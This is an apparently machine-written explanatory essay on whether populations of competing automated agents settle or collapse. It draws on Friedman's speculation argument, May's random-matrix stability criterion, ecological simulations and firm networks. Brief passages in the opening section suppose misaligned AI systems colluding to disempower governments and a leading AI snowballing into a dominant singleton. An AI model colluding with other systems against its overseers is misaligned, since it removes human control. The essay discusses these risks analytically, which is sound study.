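# Do Populations of Competing Automated Agents Stabilize or Crash?

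## The claim that competing programs settle down, and what settling means

An agent is a program or person that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Its strategy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A population of competing automated agents is a set of computer programs that act in a shared environment, each pursuing its own goal. Examples include trading programs on a stock exchange and the pricing programs of rival online shops. Such populations now also include AI agents that run on large language models. These agents can plan, use software tools and deal with strangers' programs. In January 2026, for example, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to complete purchases (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

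Many people expect populations of competing automated agents to settle down. On this view, agents keep each other in check by pursuing their own gain, mistakes attract rivals that profit by correcting them, and the population reaches a balance that people find tolerable. If that is right, not every agent has to work well, because the population will make up for the bad ones. The expectation rests on three arguments, the oldest of which comes from economics.

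### Rivals as checks on one another

OpenAI's founders argued for competition among AI systems in December 2015, when the company began as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023) says they had concluded that many competing systems would provide checks and balances on each other. Sam Altman compared AI systems to people, most of whom are good and together contain the bad ones. Elektor Magazine quotes him as saying that, likewise, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

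The most recent version comes from the technologist Ramez Naam, who calls it "plural AI". Its opposite is a singleton, one system that dominates all the rest. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) wants developers to use their AIs to check each other's. He also says the preference for plural AI would be undone by a belief that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. This limits the argument, because mutual checking takes time to work and cannot work if a single failure causes extinction.

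Beren Millidge describes how competing AIs could keep one another in check in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that Millidge calls highly speculative. A leading AI has more resources, so it grows faster and widens its lead. If nothing stops it, it becomes a singleton. But the weaker AIs can anticipate this and combine against the leader, much as players do in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. Provided no AI is strong enough to beat a coalition of the others, Millidge expects a "somewhat stable" oligopoly. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that rivals need only neutralise a breakthrough, which usually takes less time than using it to dominate. Wu concludes that competition among AIs is better for humanity than rule by one. However, the dissertation stipulates that the situations it discusses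 stay stable for a significant time, so it assumes the stability that is in dispute here.

All of this requires the rivals to keep competing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

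### Profit as a corrector of errors

Milton Friedman made the economic argument in his 1953 essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates". Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, ranks it among the most influential articles on exchange-rate systems of the Bretton Woods years, the post-war decades of fixed rates. Friedman was answering the fear that speculators would make floating currencies swing wildly. According to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010), he replied that calling speculation destabilizing is largely the same as saying "that speculators lose money".

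To push a price further from its normal level, a speculator has to buy when it is already high and sell when it is already low. A speculator who buys 100 units at 12 and sells them at 8 loses 400. One who does the reverse gains 400, and also raises the low price and lowers the high one. Losses then drive out the destabilizing speculators, while the stabilizing ones prosper. *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* describes the outcome as stabilizing speculators becoming relatively more numerous. In present-day terms, Friedman was describing an ecology of strategies, a population in which each strategy's success depends on which others are present and how large they are.

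John Maynard Keynes had already supplied the main objection in *The General Theory*. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who win by picking the faces that the other entrants will pick. Winning depends on guessing average opinion, and the faces themselves hardly matter. The same holds for an asset whose price differs from its fundamental value, which is its worth based on the income it will produce. In Keynes's example, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 three months later. So the trader who could correct the error doesn't buy. The reverse case is worse for Friedman's argument. A trader who buys an asset worth 8 at 10 and sells it at 12 to a later buyer has made money while helping to push the price away from its value. The eventual loss may fall on someone else.

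Economists never resolved this in general terms because the answer can depend on the kind of shock. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist built one model in which Friedman is right and another in which he is wrong. Speculators seek profit in both, but shocks to the growth of the money supply last longer in the second. When the shocks are brief, speculators buy a temporarily weak currency because they expect it to recover, and their purchases steady the exchange rate. When the shocks persist, speculators do better by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones, which makes the rate more volatile. Data might have narrowed the dispute, but *The Profitability of Speculators in Currency Futures Markets* (2004), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that researchers have lacked representative figures on who speculates because currency trading is so scattered.

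### The balance we see around us

The remaining argument appeals to experience. Forests, economies and societies contain huge numbers of self-interested members and mostly do not collapse. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* applies this to AI by comparing it with nature, arguing that interactions there overwhelmingly end in mutualism, avoidance of conflict or indifference. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam argues from history that the societies that have proved resilient are plural ones.

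We see only the systems that survived, which can make balance look more common than it is. Suppose a hundred communities form, and within a decade ninety collapse and ten reach some balance. A visitor in the fiftieth year would find ten balanced communities and may well conclude that communities tend towards balance, though only one in ten reached it. Surviving systems may also have lost many of their original members. Lake Victoria still has an ecosystem but has lost hundreds of species of cichlid fish, Guam has lost most of its forest birds, and most start-up companies fail while the business world carries on. Long-lived systems show that balance is possible, but they don't show how often a new mixture of agents reaches it or how many of the original members are left when it does. Finding that out requires counting from the beginning and including the failures, which is roughly what theoretical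 ecologists did when they began to study ecosystems with randomly chosen interactions.

The objection does not show that populations of AI agents will crash. It removes one reason for confidence that they won't.

### Four questions in one word

Whether competing programs "settle" involves four questions: whether a resting state exists, whether the agents reach it, whether it survives shocks, and whether it is good for those who depend on it. Answering yes to one does not answer the others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the formal vocabulary for distinguishing them.

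An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave unless something disturbs it. In game theory, the usual kind is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A Markov game is a model in which several agents' actions jointly determine what happens next and what each agent earns. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 1964 proof that every finite Markov game has at least one equilibrium. Such games typically have several.

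A population may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium π* contains every starting set of strategies π₀ from which πₜ, the set after t rounds of adaptation, approaches π* as t grows. Two populations with the same agents and incentives can therefore end up in different places because they started with different strategies. A population that starts outside every basin never settles. It may follow a cycle, repeating the same sequence of states, or it may be chaotic, which means that its motion stays bounded but never repeats, and tiny initial differences grow quickly. Even a simple rule can produce chaos. For example, if a number between 0 and 1 is doubled each round and any whole-number part is dropped, the result always stays between 0 and 1, yet two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth are about half a unit apart after nine rounds.

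An equilibrium is locally stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A large disturbance can still carry the system into another basin. Even after a small one, the system can swing violently before it settles, as in a flash crash, a steep price fall that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The US stock market had one on 6 May 2010. Trivedi and colleagues also use a stricter test, stochastic stability, which identifies where a system spends its time when small random disturbances never stop. In the long run, the system is likely to end up in an equilibrium that passes this test. But for some kinds of adaptation the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the population, and in the meantime the system may sit in a harmful equilibrium.

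Persistence, by contrast, means that the members of a system remain present, whether or not their numbers fluctuate. Predators and prey can cycle for centuries without either dying out, so they persist without settling. People who call a multi-agent world "stable" often mean that it persists, and sometimes mean something broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines multi-agent stability as resilience against failures that arise from agents' interactions, such as coordination failures and cascades. A population could be locally stable and still lack this resilience.

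**Welfare.** An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy of AI agents that buy from one another, and proves that there is always an equilibrium in which no agent buys from another. With three agents, there can also be an equilibrium in which two trade and the third sells nothing, and another in which each spends half its money on each of the other two. If the arrival of a new AI system moves a population from equilibrium A to equilibrium B, Trivedi and colleagues measure the loss as W(A) − W(B), where W is welfare. W can be the sum of everyone's returns or the return of whoever does worst, and these two measures can rank the equilibria differently.

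Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for decentralised AI, lists "inherent instability" and the chance that society gets stuck in bad equilibria among the risks. Millidge worries that competition could push AIs to become less aligned with human interests, or let less aligned ones outcompete them. The result would be a stable oligopoly that serves people badly. A population may therefore settle in a good state, settle in a harmful one, or not settle at all.

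### Seven sensible agents

Whether a population settles depends on how its members respond to change. Negative feedback pushes against a change, as when traders sell an asset because its price has risen too far. Positive feedback pushes a change further, as in Millidge's snowball. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes another case of positive feedback, in which agents that would never spread misinformation on their own still generate a cascade that amplifies a false belief. Real populations may contain both kinds at different speeds, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses systems that combine short-term positive feedback with long-term negative feedback.

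It is tempting to equate negative feedback with stability. The following example contains nothing but negative feedback, and it can still blow up.

Suppose the price of an asset is 10 above its fundamental value. Each of N agents follows the same cautious rule of trading just enough to close 30% of the gap. They all see the same price and trade at the same time. Together they move the price by 0.3N times the gap, so each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.3N.

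| Agents acting at once | Multiplier | Gap after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Gap after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 7, 4.9, 3.43, 2.40 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −8, 6.4, −5.12, 4.10 | 1.07 |
| 7 | −1.1 | −11, 12.1, −13.31, 14.64 | 25.94 |

Three agents close more of the gap than one does, leaving only a tenth of it. Six agents overshoot, so the price lands below value, then above it, but each swing is smaller than the last. With seven agents, the swings grow. A gap of zero is an equilibrium in every row, because agents that see no gap do not trade, but this equilibrium is locally stable with six agents and unstable with seven.

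The gap shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the number of agents times the share each one closes must stay below 2. At exactly 2, the gap cycles. For example, twenty agents that each close 10% send it from 10 to −10 and back indefinitely. Above 2, the swings in the formula grow without end. Real traders run out of money and share prices cannot fall below zero, so an actual market would hit some limit, and its behavior there would depend on which limit it hit.

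No agent in the example is reckless. Any one of them, alone in the market, would bring the price smoothly back to value.

If the same agents act in turn, each seeing the price after the previous one has traded, every agent multiplies the gap it finds by 0.7, so a full pass multiplies the gap by 0.7 to the power N. Three agents leave 34% of it, six leave 12% and seven leave 8%. The price can no longer overshoot, however many agents there are, and each additional agent shrinks the gap further. Acting in turn does correct less of the gap when agents are few, since three agents acting at once would have left only 10%. The claim that many competitors correct errors therefore holds without qualification when agents act in turn, but only up to a certain number of agents when they act together.

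Agents act "at once" if each trades on a price it read before the others' trades registered. Seven programs that trade a millisecond apart on the same stale quote still produce the multiplier of −1.1.

The N agents could also avoid the trouble by each closing only 30% divided by N. To do that, they need to know N, or at least how many others follow a similar rule. On the open internet they may have no way to find out. Reid and colleagues warn that no organisation deploying an agent there can observe many agents' reliance on the same few models.

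## The mathematics of large ecosystems

The seven agents in that example all reacted to one price. In an ecosystem, each species reacts to several others in different ways: foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful, but rabbits decline when foxes are plentiful. Until the 1970s, most ecologists thought this variety kept ecosystems in balance. According to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, the idea that "complexity begets stability" was conventional wisdom by 1880. In 1955, the ecologist Robert MacArthur offered a mechanism, observing that food webs are more stable when energy has more paths through them (Thorne 2026, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*). A fox that eats voles and birds as well as rabbits, for example, can survive if the rabbits die out.

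The hope for plural AI rests on much the same reasoning, that one system's failure matters less when others remain. But links between species also spread harm. When rabbits die out, foxes turn to voles, and whatever depends on the voles suffers next. MacArthur's argument includes the benefit of an extra path but not this harm.

### Random networks by computer

For *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), Gardner generated random systems of two to ten variables while working under the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby at the University of Illinois. Each variable, left alone, returned to rest after a disturbance. Gardner drew the variables' effects on one another at random from between −1 and 1, set a chosen share of them to zero, and checked whether the whole system still returned to rest. Checking every possible ten-variable system on an IBM 7094 would have taken about 2.6 × 10⁹⁴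 years, so he tested samples.

Systems of ten variables were almost always stable if they had less than about 15% of the possible links, or 13 to 14 of 90, and almost always unstable if they had more. Larger systems had to be sparser. To be stable three times out of four, a system could have at most 88% of its possible links with two variables, 42% with four, and 17% with ten.

Gardner used loops to explain why adding links can make a system unstable. Suppose that A affects B and B affects C, with no effects in the other direction. A settles by itself, then B settles because A has stopped disturbing it, and then C settles. A disturbance can grow only if it returns to where it began, and adding links creates more routes for it to return.

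Gardner and Ashby published their simulations of systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables in 1970. Two years later Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, found a formula for any large system.

### May's criterion

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_S be the populations of S species. Each one changes at a rate that may depend on all of them:

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x₁, …, x_S)

At an equilibrium every fᵢ is zero. Now shift each population by a small amount yᵢ. For small shifts, a straight-line approximation to fᵢ is accurate, and the shifts themselves obey

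dyᵢ/dt = Mᵢ₁y₁ + Mᵢ₂y₂ + … + MᵢSy_S

The numbers Mᵢⱼ form the community matrix, which describes how a small change in each species affects the growth of every other near equilibrium. The solutions of these equations are combinations of patterns that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of M. Eigenvalues can be complex, with a real part that gives the pattern's growth rate and an imaginary part that makes it oscillate. The equilibrium is locally stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so it is enough to find the rightmost eigenvalue in the complex plane.

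In a system of two species, each returns to equilibrium at rate d when alone, a is the effect of the second on the first, and b is the effect of the first on the second. The eigenvalues are −d ± √(ab). If d is 1 and both effects are 0.5, the rightmost eigenvalue is −0.5 and disturbances die away. If both effects are 1.2, it is 0.2 and disturbances grow, even though each species is stable alone.

A community of 100 species has 10,000 such numbers, and nobody had measured them. May borrowed a method from nuclear physics. As *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) recounts, Eugene Wigner had reproduced many features of the uranium nucleus by replacing its exact equations with a large random matrix. May filled the community matrix in the same spirit:

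- Every diagonal entry is −d, the self-damping that brings a species back to equilibrium when it is alone.
- Each other entry is zero with probability 1 − C. Here C is the connectance, the share of possible interactions that exist.
- The remaining entries come from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which measures the strength of interactions. Helpful and harmful effects are equally likely.

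Without the diagonal, the eigenvalues of such a matrix fill a disc around zero. Baron (2026) states in *Random matrix theory* that if an N × N matrix has independent entries with mean zero and variance 1/N, its eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 as N grows. The entries of May's matrix have variance Cσ², which is SCσ² times 1/S, so the radius is √(SCσ²) = σ√(SC).

Roughly speaking, the square root arises because the random influences on each species mostly cancel. Each species receives about SC influences of size σ, some pushing up and others down, so their sum is typically about σ√(SC), far less than SC times σ. One pass through the network therefore multiplies a disturbance by about σ√(SC).

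Adding the diagonal moves the whole disc to the left by d. Its rightmost point is then −d + σ√(SC), and the equilibrium is stable if

σ√(SC) < d

If σ = 0.3, C = 0.1 and d = 1, a community of 100 species is stable, because σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, which is less than d. With 125 species it is 0.3 × √12.5, or 1.06, and the community is unstable. The limit is about 111 species. Just below it, recovery is already slow. A single species on its own recovers from most of a disturbance in one unit of time, but the slowest disturbance in the community of 100 takes about twenty units to shrink by the same proportion. In the community of 125, the fastest-growing disturbance doubles about every eleven units.

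The number of species affects stability only through SC, the average number of other species that affect each one. A community of 1,000 with a connectance of 0.01 has ten influences per species and the same value of 0.95 as the community of 100. May's result therefore limits how many strong connections each member can have in a stable community, and growth exceeds that limit only if new members add to the number of connections existing members have.

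May also used Gardner and Ashby's figures to show that grouping species can make a community more likely to be stable. Twelve species linked at random with 15% connectance were practically never stable. When the same number of links ran only within three separate groups of four, the community was stable 35% of the time. The gain is limited because all three groups have to be stable at once.

According to *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems*, this work nearly reversed ecologists' view of diversity, from a source of stability to a source of instability.

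### Which pairs help and which harm

May's matrix doesn't account for the kind of relationship two species have. If foxes gain from rabbits, rabbits normally lose from foxes, but May drew the two effects independently. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) worked out how stability changes when the two effects within a pair are correlated.

In the two-species formula, ab is positive if both effects have the same sign, and its square root pushes one eigenvalue to the right. Two species that help each other form a positive feedback loop. Two competitors do too, because a rise in one lowers the other, which reduces the competition the first one faces. If the signs are opposite, as with predator and prey, ab is negative and its square root is imaginary. The pair then oscillates, but the real part of both eigenvalues stays at −d however strong the interaction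 is.

In a large community, predator–prey pairs squeeze the disc of eigenvalues into a tall, narrow ellipse, while an equal mixture of competitive and mutualistic pairs stretches it sideways. Let m be the average strength of an interaction, ignoring its sign. Allesina and Tang derived these conditions:

- for predator–prey pairs, σ√(SC)(1 − m²/σ²) < d
- for the mixture, σ√(SC)(1 + m²/σ²) < d

*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives the general form as σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects within a pair. If strengths follow a normal distribution, m²/σ² is 2/π, or about 0.64. The table applies the formulas with C = 0.1 and d = 1, and includes communities in which all interactions are mutualistic.

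| Type of pair | Stable when | Largest stable community, σ = 0.3 | Largest stable community, σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | σ√(SC)(1 − 2/π) < d | 841 | 3,365 |
| Random | σ√(SC) < d | 111 | 444 |
| Half competition, half mutualism | σ√(SC)(1 + 2/π) < d | 41 | 165 |
| Mutualism only | σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d | 42 | 84 |

Halving the strength of interactions quadruples the limit in the first three rows but only doubles it for mutualism. Mutualistic influences are all positive, so they don't cancel, and their total grows in proportion to the number of partners rather than its square root.

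These formulas are accurate for large communities but less so for small ones. Allesina and Tang checked them by generating 1,000 matrices for each case. With C = 0.1 and d = 4σ, the predator–prey formula gave a limit of 1,211 species and the simulations gave 1,201. For mutualism, the formula gave 51 and the simulations gave 41.

Two findings contradicted what ecologists had believed. First, weak interactions lower the size limit for stable predator–prey communities, although they were thought to stabilize food webs. If σ stays the same and most interactions are weak, m is small, so the stabilizing term m²/σ² shrinks. If all interactions are equally strong, m equals σ, the ellipse collapses to a vertical line, and a predator–prey community can be stable at any size. Second, realistic food-web structure reduced stability. With C = 0.1 and d = 2σ, an unstructured predator–prey web remained stable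 up to 314 species, and a random community up to 50. A predator–prey web arranged by the niche model, a standard method for generating realistic food webs, remained stable up to 149.

The predator–prey advantage also depends on every species responding continuously and without delay, as these equations assume. The agents in the earlier example acted in rounds, and negative feedback alone was enough to make the price gap blow up. Species that update in rounds can become unstable in the same way. Suppose that d = 1 and that species update once per unit of time. A disturbance then shrinks only if every eigenvalue of the matrix without its diagonal lies within a distance of 1 from zero. The tall ellipse first crosses this limit at its top and bottom, where its half-height is σ√(SC)(1 + 2/π). The limit for predator–prey pairs at σ = 0.3 falls from 841 species to 41, the same as for the mixture.

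### After the equilibrium fails

May's criterion applies to an equilibrium with every species present, but does not establish that one exists. An equilibrium is *feasible* if all its populations are positive. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) describes feasibility as "a primary but neglected concept" in the debate about complexity.

Suppose that two species compete. Alone, the first would settle at a population of 1 and the second at 0.4. Each individual limits the other species half as much as one of that species' own members does. At an equilibrium with both present, N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1 and 0.5N₁ + N₂ = 0.4, which gives N₁ = 1.07 and N₂ = −0.13. A population cannot be negative, so the two species cannot coexist at equilibrium, even though their interactions are mild. The second species dies out and the first settles at 1.

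Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, therefore started from a pool of species with random interactions and asked which of them would survive together. The model is the generalized Lotka–Volterra equation, in which each species grows towards its own carrying capacity and the others speed up or slow down its growth. The survivors competed less, helped each other more and had higher carrying capacities than the species in the pool. When Bunin gave a community of the same size new random interactions, only a fraction of its species persisted. The species left after extinctions are thus better suited to living together than those in a new community of the same size, which is the survivorship problem from the previous section in mathematical form.

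Bunin found three regimes. In the first, the community has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. In the second, it has several possible long-run outcomes, which may be equilibria or cycles, and the one it reaches depends on its history. In the third, populations grow without limit because mutual help exceeds self-damping, and the equations are no longer realistic.

*Demographic noise in complex ecological communities* (2022) shows that the single equilibrium loses its stability when σ√S reaches √2 (about 1.41). This threshold assumes that all species interact, that each one's effect on another is unrelated to the reverse effect, and that self-damping is set to 1. The initial pool can exceed May's limit of 1 because some of its species go extinct. At the new threshold only half survive, and σ√S for the survivors equals 1.

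*Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) contains simulations of 100 species on both sides of this threshold. When σ√S was 1, the populations settled. At 2, they kept changing. The system sometimes seemed to approach a resting state, then left it along an unstable direction. Someone who observed it only during one of these quiet periods could easily have concluded that it had settled. At 4, the populations grew without bound.

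An unstable ecosystem can become stable by losing species. Large population swings drive some species extinct, leaving fewer destabilizing links among the rest, and the community eventually settles. In *Complex interactions can create persistent fluctuations in high-diversity ecosystems*, Roy, Barbier and colleagues (2020) simulated a community of 250 species living in one place. Each possible interaction existed with probability 1/8, and σ√(SC) was about 2.5. Species died out until the rest reached a stable equilibrium.

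The researchers then linked eight such places by migration and let the strength of each interaction vary slightly between them, with a correlation of 0.95. Some species died out at first, but then the losses almost stopped, and the number of species was still unchanged after around 100,000 time units. The populations kept fluctuating chaotically, over several orders of magnitude. About 80% more species survived in this fluctuating system than when the researchers forced the same system to a fixed point.

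Migration let a species that had collapsed in one place return from another where it was doing well, so it disappeared only if it collapsed everywhere at once. *Can endogenous fluctuations persist in high-diversity ecosystems?* (Roy, Barbier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, estimates how long that takes. In one place the typical wait is τP^a, where τ is the time scale of the fluctuations, P is the population size and a depends on how violent the fluctuations are. With M places the exponent becomes roughly M times as large. If P is 10,000 and a is 0.5, for example, the wait grows from 100τ in one place to 10¹⁶τ in eight.

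This protection fails if heavy migration or identical conditions synchronize the populations in different places, because a species that collapses in one place then collapses in all of them. Differences of a few percent in the interactions from place to place were enough to prevent this.

Other models also fluctuate without an outside shock. *Many-species ecological fluctuations as a jump process from the brink of extinction* (2023) describes communities in which rare species multiply while common ones decline, so the dominant species keep changing. In *Dynamical persistence in high-diversity resource-consumer communities*, Dalmedigos and Bunin (2020) modeled species that compete for resources and keep arriving from outside. If there are fewer species than resources, the community reaches a stable equilibrium. If there are more, any equilibrium is either unstable or easily upset by small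 changes to the model, and the populations keep fluctuating.

Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, call an ecosystem viable if at least one of its species survives in the long run. By that measure, persistence rises with complexity, chiefly because species that benefit others create niches for them. The standard is lenient. A community that begins with 100 species and ends with five meets it, even though losing the other 95 could harm anyone who depended on them.

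### Communities that steady as they grow

May held σ fixed while S grew, but in many systems σ would fall, because a predator with forty kinds of prey takes less from each than a predator with ten. Suppose each species divides a total influence of 3 equally among its partners. With ten partners, each link has a strength of 0.3, and σ√(SC) is 0.95, as before. With forty partners, each link has a strength of 0.075, and σ√(SC) falls to 0.47, so the larger community is more stable. If strength declined more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S, size would have no effect.

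May himself concluded that species with many partners should interact with them weakly, but his mathematics does not require this. The outcome depends on whether something in the system, such as a limited appetite, forces each link to weaken as the number of links grows. The next section presents some of the evidence from living communities that can test this.

The result also changes when interactions involve more than two species, for example when a third species alters how strongly two others compete. In *High-order species interactions shape ecosystem diversity*, Bairey, Kelsic and Kishony (2016) found in simulations that adding species made communities more sensitive to two-way interactions and less sensitive to four-way ones, but did not change their sensitivity to three-way ones. A community with both two-way and four-way interactions can therefore be unstable if it has too few species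 or too many.

In *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics*, Meena, Hens and colleagues (2020) object to modelling a community with a random matrix. The entries of a real community matrix depend on how its members interact and how many connections each one has. In an epidemic that has become permanent, for example, a person with many contacts is infected nearly all the time. If that person recovers, their contacts soon reinfect them, so the disturbance disappears quickly. One more infected contact makes hardly any difference. The best-connected members of this network are therefore strongly damped and respond weakly to each neighbour, a pattern that would be missed if the matrix entries were drawn independently at random.

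Meena and colleagues derived the matrix from the equations of motion and found that in a network of N members the real part of the leading eigenvalue behaves like

N^Q (1 − K/N^z)

K is the strength of self-damping, and the exponents Q and z depend on the form of the interactions and on how unevenly connections are distributed across the network. If z is negative, K/N^z grows with N and eventually exceeds 1 however small K is, so a large enough network is always stable. If z is positive, K/N^z shrinks toward zero as N grows, so a large enough network is always unstable. If z is zero, stability depends on K. z is always zero in a network whose members all have similar numbers of connections, so large size can guarantee stability only if a few members have vastly more connections than the rest.

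They tested the sign of z on 7,387 matrices, and it misclassified about 8%. They also ran seven kinds of dynamics, including epidemics, gene regulation and power grids, on five networks each, and the matrices had the predicted patterns. The theory assumes that all members follow the same type of rule and that their interactions are either all cooperative or all adversarial. In simulations with a mixture, the patterns often survived, but partly because members with many hostile neighbours died out, leaving mostly positive links. A follow-up, *Origins of Instability in Dynamical Systems on Undirected Networks* (2025), finds that the eigenvalue that decides stability can depend mainly on a few members with unusually many or unusually few connections. It also calls for experimental data to confirm the theory.

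Meena and colleagues present their result as an answer to May, and it does show that size can stabilize a system. Whether that is desirable depends on which state is stabilized. In the epidemic model, the state in which the disease is everywhere becomes unshakeable when the network is large and uneven.

Thorne, writing in April 2026, asks whether one particular system is stable, without using random matrices. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892. If one can find a quantity that measures the total size of a disturbance and prove that it always shrinks, the equilibrium is stable. The simplest candidate is the sum of the squared displacements from equilibrium, y₁² + y₂² + …. For one predator and one prey, let b be the loss the predator causes in the prey's growth, c the gain the prey causes in the predator's growth, and d the self-damping of each species.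 The sum shrinks whenever half the difference between b and c is smaller than d. If b is 5 and c is 4.5, half the difference is 0.25, so a self-damping of 1 is more than enough, even though both effects are far stronger than the damping.

Thorne extends the test to species that differ in self-damping, and to measures that give some species more weight than others. Another version gives a guaranteed speed of recovery. This would distinguish a robust community from one like the 100 species above, which is stable but twenty times slower to recover than its members. Computers can search for a suitable measure efficiently, but the method needs the actual matrix, which ecologists rarely have, and Thorne does not apply it to any real community. Thorne writes that the approach does not negate May's results. May's results describe what usually happens in communities without structure, and a Lyapunov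 test can show that a given community is an exception.

### Networks of firms

The same mathematics applies wherever many parts affect one another. Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, used it for firms that buy from each other. In their basic model, a firm cannot substitute one input for another. They cite the 2011 tsunami in Japan, after which shortages of a few seemingly minor parts disrupted car production.

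Suppose that every firm has c suppliers and needs J units from each to run its process once, which yields z units of its own product. Competition drives profits to zero, so revenue just covers the cost of inputs and labour. If all firms are alike and V is the labour cost, the price p satisfies zp = Jcp + V, which gives

p = V/(z − Jc)

With J = 1, V = 1 and seven suppliers, a productivity of 8 gives a price of 1. At 7.1 the price is 10, and at 6.9 it is −10, so no workable equilibrium exists because the firms would use up more of one another's products than they make. This is the feasibility problem again. As with mutualism, the limit depends on c itself rather than its square root, because every link is a need and none offset each other.

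Near the limit, a small shock can do great damage. Moran and Bouchaud simulated 1,500 firms with four suppliers each, placed the economy just inside the limit and lowered one firm's productivity slightly. In many cases little happened. When a crisis did follow, its size depended on how much the firms' productivities differed. Nearly all the firms failed together if their productivities were similar, while very unequal productivities led to crises of all sizes, from a few firms to a large part of the economy. Allowing firms to substitute inputs helped, and with enough substitution the economy became stable again.

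Moran and Bouchaud conjecture that economies keep drifting towards this limit. In their model, the network becomes more fragile when a new firm buys from existing firms and sells to them, or when a technology needs more inputs. At a productivity of 8, an eighth supplier destroys the equilibrium. Profit targets also make the network more fragile. If firms aim to keep 10% of sales as profit, a productivity of 8 is equivalent to one of 7.2, and the price rises from 1 to 5. At 12.5%, the equilibrium disappears. After a crisis, firms accept lower margins, the economy recovers, and the drift begins again.

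Friedman argued that the search for profit removes the traders who destabilize a market, but in this model it uses up the slack that keeps the network workable, even though no firm acts foolishly. The drift remains a conjecture. The model compares equilibria and has no dynamics, so a negative price marks a crisis without showing how it would unfold. Firms in the model also cannot look for new suppliers during a crisis. Moran and Bouchaud expect that firms would try to, and that the crises would be real to the extent that finding a replacement takes time or money.

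## What real ecosystems and laboratory communities show

The largest test of May's criterion on real food webs suggests that links weaken as a community grows, as they would if each predator had a limited appetite. It also suggests that this weakening is only part of what keeps the webs stable.

### Measured food webs

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) analysed 116 food webs from the sea, fresh water and land. Each web came from Ecopath, a fisheries modelling tool that records the biomass, growth rate, diet and food consumption of each group of organisms. The researchers used these figures to calculate how strongly each predator depresses its prey and how much each prey feeds its predator, and built a community matrix for each web from the results. They had no data on self-damping, so they set it to zero and compared the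 webs' rightmost eigenvalues, each of which equals the amount of self-damping that web would need to be stable.

Neither the number of species (S) nor the connectance (C) of the real webs had any detectable relation to stability, although May's random matrices predict that larger and better-connected webs will be less stable. May's combined measure, σ√(SC), explained only 4% of the variation in stability between webs. When the researchers shuffled the webs into random ones with the same S, C and σ, it explained 66%.

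Links were weaker in larger webs, with σ falling as SC rose (rank correlation −0.64). But many webs still had stronger interactions than May's criterion would allow, and the shuffled webs lost stability even though their σ was unchanged. The arrangement of links in real webs therefore had to explain the rest. To identify what mattered, Jacquet and colleagues removed features of the real webs in different combinations, using 1,000 random versions of each web.

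The most important feature was that real webs have many very weak links and a few strong ones. Replacing these with normally distributed strengths almost fully restored May's relation, with complexity explaining about 65% of the variation in stability. The next most important feature was that a predator's harm to its prey is paired with a matching gain for the predator. Breaking this pairing restored a weaker relation, with complexity explaining 20% of the variation. Scrambling who eats whom made the webs somewhat less stable but did not make their stability depend on complexity.

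The result for weak links seems to contradict Allesina and Tang, whose formulas imply that weak links destabilize predator–prey communities. But those formulas describe very large communities, and these webs had only 6 to 54 groups. In webs this small, a cluster of two to five species often determined the rightmost eigenvalue, and such a cluster is less likely to contain several strong links if most links are weak. Larger webs also had a higher proportion of weak links, which Jacquet and colleagues attribute to the arrival of predators with increasingly broad diets.

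Other surveys do not all agree. Neutel and Thorne (2014), in *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles*, also found no relation between complexity and stability. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* notes that researchers have reported both positive and negative correlations between the number of groups in a food web and its stability.

None of these surveys can show how often a new food web turns out to be stable. Ecopath assumes that every group's biomass is constant, so all 116 webs have an equilibrium by construction. The webs had also lasted long enough for someone to measure them, so the sample leaves out any that failed.

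### Steady totals, unsteady members

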